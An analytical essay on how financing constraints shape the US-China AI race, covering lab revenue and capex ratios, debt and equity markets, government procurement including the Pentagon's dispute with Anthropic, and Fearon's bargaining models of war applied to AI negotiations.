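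Chinese labs earn much less from customers than American labs do. They usually publish their models, so anyone with the hardware can run them without paying the developer. They also charge less. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026), citing Rhodium, reports that a standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most Chinese frontier models and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's Claude models. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than a million yuan a day from them. Moonshot now gets more than half of its revenue from abroad and MiniMax gets 61%, which gives foreign governments some leverage over the labs' income as well as their chips.

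### Spending and revenue compared

Moody's compared Chinese and American technology companies' capex in August in *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026). It expected the leading Chinese companies to raise their capex from $65 billion in 2025 to about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. It expected the six American companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

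The Americans therefore outspend the Chinese by a little under six to one. The Bank of Finland's BOFIT *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) cites a Rhodium estimate that the ratio was nearer ten to one in 2025. But the gap in dollars is still growing, from about $645 billion in 2026 to $835 billion in 2027 on Moody's figures. Rhodium expects China to spend more in 2027 than Moody's does, at $193 billion.

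Some Chinese economists think these comparisons make China look too weak. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that a team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Beijing think tank, put total AI spending in 2026 at $220 billion for China and $840 billion for America, or about one to four. The Chinese total includes $60 billion for training and running models. The American total is so close to other estimates of capex alone that it may leave these costs out. China's $160 billion of capex is 19% of the American total, which is within Rhodium's range of 15% to 20%.

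Rhodium's data allow a simple comparison of spending with the revenue it brings in. Model revenue here is annual recurring revenue, which is the latest month's income multiplied by 12.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised model revenue, summer 2026 | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $10.7 billion (all Chinese models) |
| AI capex, 2026 | about $800 billion | $139 billion |
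| Revenue divided by capex | 13% | 7.7% |

The American ratio is about 1.7 times the Chinese one, and it excludes revenue that Google, Microsoft and others earn from their own models. Neither ratio measures profit. Data centres last for years, so one year's revenue need not cover one year's capex. If the hardware lasted five years, each year's share of 2026 capex would be about $160 billion in the United States and $28 billion in China. Model revenue would cover roughly two-thirds of the American share and under two-fifths of the Chinese share, and companies would still have to pay for power and staff.

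Some of the return also never appears as model revenue. Tencent attributes part of the 22% rise in its second-quarter marketing revenue to AI that improved its advertising. Chinese AI companies' revenue is growing quickly too. In September, Z.ai told investors that it expected annualised revenue of $3 billion by the end of the year, up from $1.8 billion at the time, according to wallstreet-online's *Milliarden-Bewertungen, aber kaum Umsatz*.

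### Whether money limits China more than chips

Logan Wright, who wrote the Rhodium study with Endeavour Tian, thinks China's shortage of money may matter more than its shortage of chips. Financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run, he told The New York Times in *China's A.I. Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (20 November 2026), as Stan (2026) reports in *China's AI financing gap*. His main reason is the mismatch between revenue and capital spending, which he considers worse in China than in the United States. Chinese labs also depend on a strong stock market, and the large companies that back them depend on consumers who are spending less. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

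Low spending can reflect a shortage of chips rather than a shortage of money, which weakens the claim. Rhodium itself notes that Tencent's capex drifted down in 2025 because it could not get AI chips. Scarcity also pushes up prices, so labs need more money for the same machine. Sellers on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand market, were asking almost $3 million for an Nvidia DGX B300 server, about eight times the American price, according to 聯合新聞網's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境*. Most of the extra cost comes from export controls.

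Rhodium also finished its study before the November rule on rented compute. For its late-2026 forecast, it assumed that Nvidia's H200 chips would keep arriving but warned that tensions could cut them off. They have since been cut off, so some of the forecast spending may not happen. Alibaba and Tencent still hold more cash than debt and can borrow at under 3%, so chip supply almost certainly limits them more than money does for now.

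But Wright is talking about the long run. If Chinese factories can supply far more chips by 2028, Chinese companies will have to find the money to buy them. Whether they can depends mainly on building costs, the state and the stock market.

#### Building costs

Chinese data centres cost less per megawatt, partly because land and construction are cheaper. The United States had 52 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and China had 28, according to International Energy Agency figures in Caixin Global's summary of Moody's August report. China has more than half as much capacity as the United States, although its companies spend about a sixth as much as US companies.

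Data centers in China get less computing from each megawatt, so they can cost less per megawatt but more per unit of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site cost about $38 million per megawatt. Anthropic's loans come to about $45 million per megawatt, counting both chips and buildings. But Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, while Anthropic's sites would cost about $45,000 if they were as efficient as OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. This suggests that cheap construction does not make up for weaker chips, though the comparison is rough because it covers only one site and one set of loans, and developers also put in their own money.

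#### The state

State money is the stronger reply to Wright. Chinese government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, though that total covers much more than AI. Still, Rhodium estimates that the whole AI industry will account for only 1.5% to 2% of Chinese investment in 2027, so Beijing could afford to do more. It similarly used state capital to build up its solar panel and electric vehicle industries, as ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* points out.

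So far, Chinese state money has gone mostly to hardware. Since 2023, state-linked sources have provided more than 60% of equity investment in Chinese AI chips and servers, while private investors have supplied most of the funding for models. TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować* reports that Wright told CNBC the government is probably unwilling to fund frontier labs directly. Rhodium attributes this to chips being a strategic priority and good collateral, while a lab's value lies in the knowledge of a few hundred researchers. DeepSeek may become an exception. Caixin Global's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) reports that the third phase of China's national chip fund was invited to join DeepSeek's financing round.

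#### The stock market

Listings helped a great deal in the first eight months of 2026, but then share prices fell. The STAR 50, a Shanghai index of technology companies, has dropped 43% since late July, and Z.ai had already lost most of its summer gains by September. Moonshot is reportedly preparing a Hong Kong listing and DeepSeek is working on one, and both would now be selling shares in a weaker market. Rhodium valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic, so their valuations have further to fall if investors start to care about revenue.

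Wright's claim is therefore strongest for the independent labs, which are nearest the frontier and have the least cash. It is weaker for the large companies and weaker still for China as a whole, because Beijing could decide to pay, which would shift the shortage to the public budget.

### How far America depends on investors

The American position looks stronger on every measure of revenue and spending, but it depends more on borrowed money. In mid-2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had about $770 billion of debt by Moody's measure, plus another $2.8 trillion of commitments that the measure mostly excludes. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers in 2026 and 2027.

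Lenders have become choosier. In February, investors bid almost $5 for every dollar of bonds that the large companies sold, according to Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok. By July they bid less than $2. Amazon had to pay slightly more interest that month to sell the longest-dated part of a $25 billion issue. The riskier end of the market looks worse. Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says* describes stress in CoreWeave's debt and a wave of private credit, meaning loans from investment funds, which disclose less than public bond markets do. Those loans fall due between 2027 and 2029, when weaker borrowers may have to refinance at higher rates.

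Technology shares also fell in the autumn, though less in the United States than in China. *Anthropic IPO* (Waters, 2026), a commentary hostile to the industry, reports that Nvidia's market value dropped below $4 trillion in November for the first time since 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that week after a personal scandal, so the drop is poor evidence of what investors think about AI.

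Anthropic's flotation on 19 November is better evidence, but it is mixed. The company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, at a price above its initial range. But the sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, when early estimates had been closer to $2 trillion, according to Global Times' *Anthropic's record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and takes these figures largely from Reuters and CNBC. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, about 14 times its annualised revenue in the summer, while its customers can mostly cut their use at any time. According to Waters, its accounts show $6.57 billion of cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026 and $110.74 billion from financing.

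None of this had lowered the forecasts for 2027 by the end of November. Moody's now expects the six American companies to spend more than $1 trillion, slightly above its August figure. JPMorgan expects AI capex to almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off, according to a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (*Moody's*, 2026). The bank also expects companies to fund this spending with $450 billion of investment-grade bonds, up from $368 billion in 2026. Moody's does expect American data centres to take longer and cost more than planned, but it blames shortages of chips and power.

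### What a market reversal would do

A loss of confidence would hurt the weakest borrowers first. Moody's expects higher borrowing costs to hurt mainly smaller cloud providers and AI developers that depend on outside funding. CoreWeave already has a junk credit rating, and in July Oracle's was two notches above junk with a negative outlook. Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers lose access to credit, the capacity it has contracted for could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Circular deals would make this worse, because a lab that cuts its orders also reduces the revenue of the companies that fund it.

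Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and their peers have hundreds of billions of dollars in cash and securities, and Moody's thinks they could keep up heavy spending for 12 to 24 months without much damage to their credit. They also own most of the AI chips in the United States. A crash would probably leave the country with fewer frontier developers and its richest companies with a larger share of its compute.

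Chips that are already running would also limit the damage. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over its lease or arrange for the racks to be sold. At Lake Mariner, one of the five data-centre sites, Google could pay the missed rent and take over the lease. Someone would still use the hardware, and export controls would prevent most Chinese buyers from purchasing it.

However, this protection fades quickly because most installed compute is new. If sales of compute grow 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of installed compute. If American companies bought only as much compute next year as this year while China stayed on trend, the American stock would end the year at about 64% of where it would otherwise have been. By the rule of thumb of 3.25 months per doubling, this would shorten the American lead by about two months. A second flat year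 would bring the loss to about five months. Buying no compute at all for one year would shorten the lead by a little over four months.

These losses are small for such a severe slump, and they are probably overestimates in one respect, since Chinese labs rely on share sales even more than American labs do and would be unlikely to stay on trend. On the other hand, the calculation counts only chips, and a lab also needs cash for electricity, researchers and failed experiments. A lab that runs out of cash may have to sell its compute to a company that uses it for something else.

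### Who pays and who sets the pace

Private investors fund most frontier AI development in the United States, although the federal government buys some of the results. If China made the race more expensive, the cost would fall first on shareholders and lenders, who would not take part in negotiations. This differs from the usual account of an arms race, in which a government pays for its weapons and eventually tires of the expense. Congress also has no large budget item that it could cut in exchange for an agreement.

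A slump in AI investment would affect the American government in other ways. The China Finance 40 Forum team estimates that investment by the big cloud companies will add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American economic growth in 2026, compared with less than 0.4 points from AI capital spending in China. A president who agreed to limit AI would risk slower growth and falling share prices. Companies would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars in leases on data centres they could no longer use as planned, and they would surely lobby against the deal. Because private investors fund the race, the American government notices its cost less than it would notice the cost of stopping.

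Reliance on private capital also weakens the government's control, because an administration would struggle to make investors keep investing if they lost confidence. A Chinese negotiator who expected an American market crash would have a reason to wait for it. Waiting would be risky, since Chinese technology shares have fallen further than American ones and China's labs depend more on the stock market.

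Beijing has more direct influence through state banks and investment funds, but it also relies on private money at the frontier. Both governments have considered reducing that reliance. The Trump administration reportedly discussed buying stakes in OpenAI and other leading labs in mid-2026, while China's national AI fund was finalising an investment in DeepSeek, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026). A government that owned part of a lab would have more say over its pace and would share the losses if the lab had to slow down.

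## Government budgets and procurement

Governments pay for only a small part of frontier AI, though they could pay for more if investors withdrew. The largest American proposal so far is a request for $46 billion of computing infrastructure that the Pentagon would own, which Congress has not yet approved. Private companies' AI capital expenditure will be about 17 times that amount in 2026 alone.

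### What the two governments spend

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, published its fiscal 2027 budget plans in April. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the total defence request at $1.45 trillion, including $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomous systems. More than half of that $102.5 billion is for drones and defences against them, and most of the rest is the $46 billion for AI infrastructure. A figure for "defence AI" can therefore double depending on whether it includes drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that one drone office's budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

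At about $45 million per megawatt, roughly what Anthropic's sites cost, $46 billion would buy about a gigawatt of capacity, or a million H100-equivalents. That is more than a third of China's total compute on ChinaTalk's lower count. The Pentagon would probably get less, because it wants hardened buildings that meet the rules for handling secret intelligence. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the plan as a multi-year effort, so the money would also arrive slowly. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives $29.5 billion for what seems to be much the same programme, and it is unclear how the two figures relate.

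The administration put the $46 billion in a $350 billion package that it hopes to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, House appropriators called this approach "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary defence bill, mainly for weapons and missile defence. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists only $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. In November, Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move 'Immediately' On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* described the package's prospects as tenuous, with few working days left before Democrats take the majority.

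In June 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and in July it signed similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Together they come to about a thousandth of American AI capex in 2026. Civilian agencies have recently spent a few billion dollars a year on AI research. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in 2024, gives academics time on computers that agencies and companies contribute.

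Beijing's spending on AI is harder to determine. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) reports a science and technology budget of 1.24 trillion yuan (roughly $170 billion) for 2025, but that covers every field of research. It also cites an estimate that companies would invest 490 billion yuan in AI that year. Those companies include China's three big state-owned telecoms operators, so part of this investment is public.

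Much Chinese state support takes the form of investment or credit. A national guidance fund, which uses state money to attract other investors, aims to draw nearly 1 trillion yuan of regional and private capital into technology. Shenzhen has a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, for the whole chip industry. Banks had lent 3.27 trillion yuan to small technology companies by the end of 2024, 21% more than a year earlier. These sums overlap and most of the money is not for frontier AI, so adding them up would greatly exaggerate China's public AI budget.

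Reuters reported in November 2025 that China also required new data centres with any state funding to use domestic AI chips, and those less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones. The rule guarantees Huawei customers, but it means public money buys less compute. If the costs at Huawei's Horinger site are typical, a dollar spent on a Huawei site buys a little over half as much compute as a dollar spent on Anthropic's sites.

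### How a state can obtain frontier capability

The quickest and usually cheapest way for a government to use a frontier system is to buy access to a company's model. The developer has already paid to build it and spreads that cost over all its customers, so the government pays only for what it uses. This arrangement fails if the supplier refuses a particular use, runs short of chips or goes bankrupt. A government can also pay a cloud company to reserve compute, which protects against a sudden shortage. But taxpayers then pay for the chips even when they sit idle, and other customers get less when compute is scarce.

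A government can buy shares in a developer or chipmaker that needs money. The cash can arrive quickly once the law allows it, and taxpayers share any losses with other investors. The Pentagon has asked for $1 billion to start an investment fund that could buy into many companies, including AI hardware companies. But a stake does not by itself give a government the right to use a company's models, and cash is not much help to a company that cannot get chips.

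Loans and guarantees let a government support more investment with the same budget, because it sets aside only what it expects to lose. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital wants $20 billion to support lending under an existing authority of $200 billion. That would be enough to support the full $200 billion if the office expected to lose about ten cents on each dollar. Lending it all to AI companies, which is not the plan, would cover a quarter of American AI capex in 2026. The danger is a general crash, in which many borrowers default together and taxpayers lose far more than the government set aside.

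When the chips already exist, a government can get them even faster by compelling companies to supply them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order companies to put government contracts ahead of others. The government still pays the company, so much of the burden falls on the customers who have to wait. However, an order cannot supply chips that have not been made, and companies can challenge it in court. The law also lets the government finance new production. The Pentagon requested $23.6 billion for this in 2027, partly for microelectronics, but new factories take years to build.

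Building its own programme gives a state the most control, but it takes the longest and taxpayers bear the whole cost. The government has to find the money, put up buildings and hire staff, and it buys its chips from the same suppliers as everyone else. It also needs a model to run on them. The Pentagon, for example, would still need a developer's models unless it trained its own or used ones that anyone can download.

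### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that relies on a company's model has to bargain with the company over price, priority and permitted uses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about permitted uses. The military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, and the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

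Both sides had a serious argument. Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's case on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), pointing out that it had been the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. A longer extract, reposted as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, accepts that the government makes military decisions but argues that some uses are beyond what AI can do reliably, and that Anthropic's contracts had never included the two disputed uses.

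Common Dreams quoted the Pentagon's spokesman as saying it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) later made the practical argument that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

The Pentagon had little financial leverage over Anthropic, because the contract was worth at most $200 million and the company already earned billions of dollars a year. Officials therefore threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, and reportedly to invoke the Defense Production Act, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request*. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that it is too important to do without. Fortune's *Dario Amodei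 says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that Amodei still refused and said the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses.

The government then carried out the first threat and went well beyond it. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. This put much more of Anthropic's income at stake than the original contract had. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks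 rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

Two courts have reached different results. The California court called the government's record "slim" and in August struck down a designation made under one law, finding that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

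ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court also found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block uses the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Their ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar other agencies from using it.

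The case may not be over. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case.

In April the appeals judges described the harm as "relatively contained" and limited to one company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) disputes this and argues that using national security powers in a disagreement over contract terms destabilises government contracting for the whole industry. Even if the Pentagon wins in court, suppliers who fear similar treatment may charge the government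 more or avoid its business.

By late November the Pentagon had given up a leading model, and Anthropic had lost business without dropping its two restrictions. Anthropic could hold out partly because investors were still willing to fund it. A lab that needed a government contract to survive would find it much harder to refuse. A slump in AI investment could therefore give a government more leverage over its own suppliers, even if it weakened the country against a rival.

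### If private money ran out

If Washington had to pay for all $800 billion of American AI capex in 2026, it would spend the equivalent of about three-quarters of this year's defence budget, or about 2.5% of GDP, assuming GDP is roughly $32 trillion. Bloomberg Government puts the 2027 defence request at $1.5 trillion, 42% more than this year's budget, which implies that this year's budget is a little under $1.06 trillion.

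The table compares what it would cost each government to take over all of its country's AI capex. The fiscal figures for China come from *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (Wright 2026) and imply a 2025 GDP of about 140 trillion yuan. The American deficit covers only the federal government, while the Chinese one includes local governments.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI capex, 2026 | $800 billion | $139 billion |
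| AI capex as a share of GDP | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Recent government deficit | about 6% of GDP | 9.0% of GDP |
| Deficit if the state paid for all AI capex | about 8.5% of GDP | 9.7% of GDP |

Washington would probably not have to pay for everything, because the big technology companies would still have their profits. According to Moody's, the six largest spenders' capex exceeds their cash flow by about $156 billion. OpenAI's share sale in March and Anthropic's financing in the first nine months of the year added another $233 billion, though the labs pay some of that to the same six companies for computing. Replacing outside money would therefore cost roughly $160 billion to $390 billion a year, or 0.5% to 1.2% of GDP.

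The United States could afford that, but Congress might not act in time. It has left the $46 billion request pending since April, and it would now have to rescue some of the country's richest companies. Government loans would probably come first, because part of the legal authority for them already exists.

China's public finances are weaker. Wright finds that tax and other ordinary revenue fell to 15.4% of GDP in 2025, compared with about 34% in the average rich country. Local governments' income from land sales has dropped to less than half its 2021 peak. Together they brought in almost 1.1 trillion yuan less than the year before. That drop was larger than all estimated investment in AI and robotics hardware that year. The banks are not much stronger. Annual new lending has fallen from more than 24 trillion yuan in early 2023 to 15.6 trillion, and a growing share goes to state companies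 and local governments that would otherwise collapse.

Even so, China's AI spending is small compared with these numbers. Its 2026 capex of about 960 billion yuan equals roughly 4% of the government's ordinary revenue and 6% of new bank lending, and Wright accepts that China can keep financing larger deficits. Matching American capex, however, would cost almost 4% of GDP, or about a quarter of ordinary revenue, and would buy less compute if the data centres had to use domestic chips. China's fiscal weakness is therefore a much bigger obstacle to catching up with American spending than to continuing at the present level.

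Beijing would not necessarily cut AI first. Wright reports that Chinese officials expect advanced technology to provide the growth they need without painful reforms. A government that believes this has a strong reason to protect AI and cut something else. Local support for AI is more exposed to cuts because the cities and provinces that provide it have lost so much income from land.

### States that cannot afford the frontier

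Most countries have no frontier developer to fund, buy into or compel. Some try to pool their money instead. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The leading supercomputers had already passed that number, so a new site would be well behind the largest ones when it opened. Pooling makes a large system affordable, but the members have to agree on where to put it and who can use it. Splitting the money among several sites is easier politically but worse for training a frontier model, which needs many chips in one place.

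Renting access to a foreign model costs far less than developing one, but the company can change its terms and its government can restrict exports. The Pentagon could not get Anthropic to drop two restrictions on use, so a small country with a much smaller contract should not expect to do better. It can instead download a model published by a Chinese lab and run it on its own hardware, where nobody else can switch it off. It would still need chips, though, and the lab might not publish the next version.

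Smaller states keep some leverage if they control something the large ones need. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Either could ask for guaranteed access to compute or models in return for cooperating on export controls. But the Dutch machines contain American parts, which gives the United States some legal control over where they go. Malaysia has less leverage, because the land and power it can offer for data centres are worth little without chips, and the American rule of 16 November showed how quickly the United States can restrict who uses them.

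Rich states without much technology can offer money, and funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have already invested in American labs. Their money would be worth more to the labs if other investors withdrew, and these states could then ask for more chips or better access in return.

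## How the cost of competing changes a bargain

A shortage of chips or money affects a negotiation by changing what a state can expect if the talks fail. The usual way to work out this effect comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting is so expensive. If two states agreed beforehand on whatever the war would settle, both would save the cost of fighting. He showed that such a deal always exists under fairly weak assumptions, so the question is why states sometimes fail to reach it.

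### The range of possible deals

Suppose two states, A and B, both want a prize worth 100. They can agree to divide it, or they can compete and the winner takes all of it. If they compete, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Competing costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize, whether they win or lose.

From competing, A can expect 100p − cA and B can expect 100(1 − p) − cB. These are their reservation values. B will therefore let A have anything up to 100p + cB, and the bargaining range is:

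100p − cA ≤ A's share ≤ 100p + cB

Suppose p is 0.7 and competing costs each side 10. A expects 70 − 10 = 60 from competing. B expects 30 − 10 = 20, so it will let A have up to 80. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 is at least as good for both sides as competing. The range is 20 wide, which equals the total the two sides save by not competing.

Now B loses some of its compute, perhaps because a foreign government cuts off its access to the data centres where it rents chips. A's chance of winning rises to 0.8. B's cost of competing rises to 20, because it has to pay more for worse chips. A now expects 80 − 10 = 70 from competing, and B expects 20 − 20 = 0, so A's share in a deal can lie between 70 and 100. B will accept less than before, and the range of possible deals is wider.

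B's lower chance of winning alone would have moved the range to between 70 and 90 without changing its width. The higher cost alone would have widened it to between 60 and 90, because money that B wastes doesn't help A win. Roughly, a shortage of chips shifts the range and a shortage of money widens it. In practice, one shortage tends to cause the other, as when Chinese resellers ask eight times the American price for an Nvidia server.

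The two sides could settle anywhere in the range. If they split the difference, A's share rises from 70 in the first case to 85 in the second. If A can make one final offer, it takes 80 in the first case and everything in the second.

Fearon points out that cA and cB also depend on how much each side wants to win. If competing costs China $100 billion, cB is 10 if Beijing values winning at $1 trillion and 20 if it values winning at $500 billion. Whether Beijing is racing for AGI, which is disputed, therefore affects cB, and a government that values the prize less should settle for a smaller share of it.

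The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that pays its own costs. In the United States, shareholders and lenders pay most of those costs. If the US government were in A's position in the first example and counted only half of A's cost, it would insist on at least 65 instead of 60.

### Where the comparison with war strains

This model applies to AI by analogy. A war usually ends and the winner can impose terms, whereas an AI race has no agreed prize or end. One country might build the first AGI while the other puts AI into more factories, and p is undefined until someone decides which of these counts as winning. Both countries could also benefit from AI without any agreement, or both could lose control of it.

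Fearon's result holds only if the prize is divisible, or if the two sides can make up the difference with payments or concessions on other issues. This assumption seems reasonable for chips and minerals, which governments can trade in any quantity, and for a cap on training runs, which they can set at any level. It is much less reasonable if the first country to build superintelligence could dictate terms to everyone else, because second place might then be worth almost nothing.

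He also assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so each would rather have half the prize for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. A government that expects to fall permanently behind may prefer the gamble. Finally, both sides have to accept that A has some true probability of winning, even if they estimate it differently.

With all this in mind, the model is better for working out the direction of an effect than its size.

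### Hidden budgets

If both sides knew p and both costs, A would never demand more than B would accept, and they would always reach a deal. Governments know much less about each other. For instance, the top of ChinaTalk's range for China's total compute is about three times the bottom.

Suppose both sides agree that p is 0.8 and A's cost is 10, but A does not know whether B's cost is 10 or 20. Call B poor if its cost is 20. A makes a single demand, and if B refuses it, they compete.

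A B that is not poor expects 20 − 10 = 10 from competing, so it will let A have at most 90. A poor B expects nothing and will give in even if A demands the whole 100 (assuming that it accepts when it has nothing to lose). A can therefore demand 90 and be sure of getting it. Or it can demand 100, which succeeds if B is poor. If B is not poor, it refuses, and A expects only 80 − 10 = 70 from the contest. If q is the probability that B is poor, demanding 100 is worth:

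100q + 70(1 − q) = 70 + 30q

This is more than 90 when q is above two thirds.

| Probability that B is poor | Value to A of demanding 100 | Value to A of demanding 90 | A's best demand | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85 | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| 70% | 91 | 90 | 100 | 70% |
| 90% | 97 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| 100% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100% |

Some evidence that B is poor can therefore make an agreement less likely. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is poor, it asks for 90 and always gets it. If A thinks the chance is 70%, it asks for everything, and there is a 30% chance that B would rather compete. When A asks for everything, this risk disappears only if A is certain that B is poor.

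Fearon proves a more general version in which B's cost can take many values. If A's own cost is low enough, its best demand always carries some risk of conflict. In the example here, if competing cost A only 2, it would likewise risk conflict by demanding everything once it thought the probability that B was poor was above about 55%. A government whose investors pay for the race may be inclined to take such a risk.

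A poor B has a reason to hide its shortage, because A demands 90 and leaves B with 10 if it believes B is rich, but leaves B with nothing if it knows B is poor. Claiming to be rich does not help, because every B would make the same claim and A would ignore it. Fearon shows that when B loses nothing by making an announcement, A makes the same demand whatever B says, at least if A does not choose its demands at random.

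To be believed, B has to do something that a poor state would find too expensive. Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilising troops. Beijing's decision to turn down Nvidia's H200s during a shortage might have been this kind of signal, since refusing chips hurts a country more when they are scarcer. But Beijing also wanted to build up its own chipmakers, which is enough to explain the decision.

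States sometimes hide strength as well. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but it could not explain its confidence without revealing how it planned to fight. A Chinese government with a large stock of smuggled chips would have a similar problem, because proving it had them would help Washington find the smugglers.

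Disagreement about the odds can eliminate the bargaining range. In the first example, each side's cost is 10. If A puts its own chance of winning at 70%, it wants at least 60. If B puts its own chance at 60%, it wants at least 50, and they cannot both be satisfied. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

Fearon argues that, under a strict definition of rationality, two states can disagree about their odds of winning only if they have different information. He accepts that real leaders may also disagree because they reason differently about a complicated problem. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because the other side stood firm. Analysts of Chinese AI reach very different conclusions from mostly the same public data, so secrecy is probably only part of the problem in AI as well.

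### Who can hold out longer

States bear the cost of a race every year, so a model in which they lose by delaying a deal fits a race better in some ways than a model of a single war. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that would both gain from an agreement but prefer different versions of it. Each waits for the other to give in, and both lose something for every year without a deal. The state that gives in first gets the version it likes less. Both then have to keep the agreement, although each could gain for a while by cheating.

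Fearon calls the state with the lower cost of disagreement the more powerful one, because it has less to lose from having no deal. In the version where neither side knows the other's cost, a state holds out for this long:

t = (1/r) × ln[c / (2(c − 1))]

Here c is the state's yearly cost of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future. Fearon sets the yearly difference in value between the better and worse deals at 1 and lets c vary between 1 and 2. With a discount rate of 10% a year, a state with a cost of 1.2 holds out for 11 years, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about four, and one with a cost of 2 gives in immediately. The important result is that the state with the lower cost waits longer and gets the better deal; the periods themselves are not forecasts.

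This result depends on the costs being private. When both states know each other's costs, the model has several solutions, and in some of them the state with the higher cost is slower to give in.

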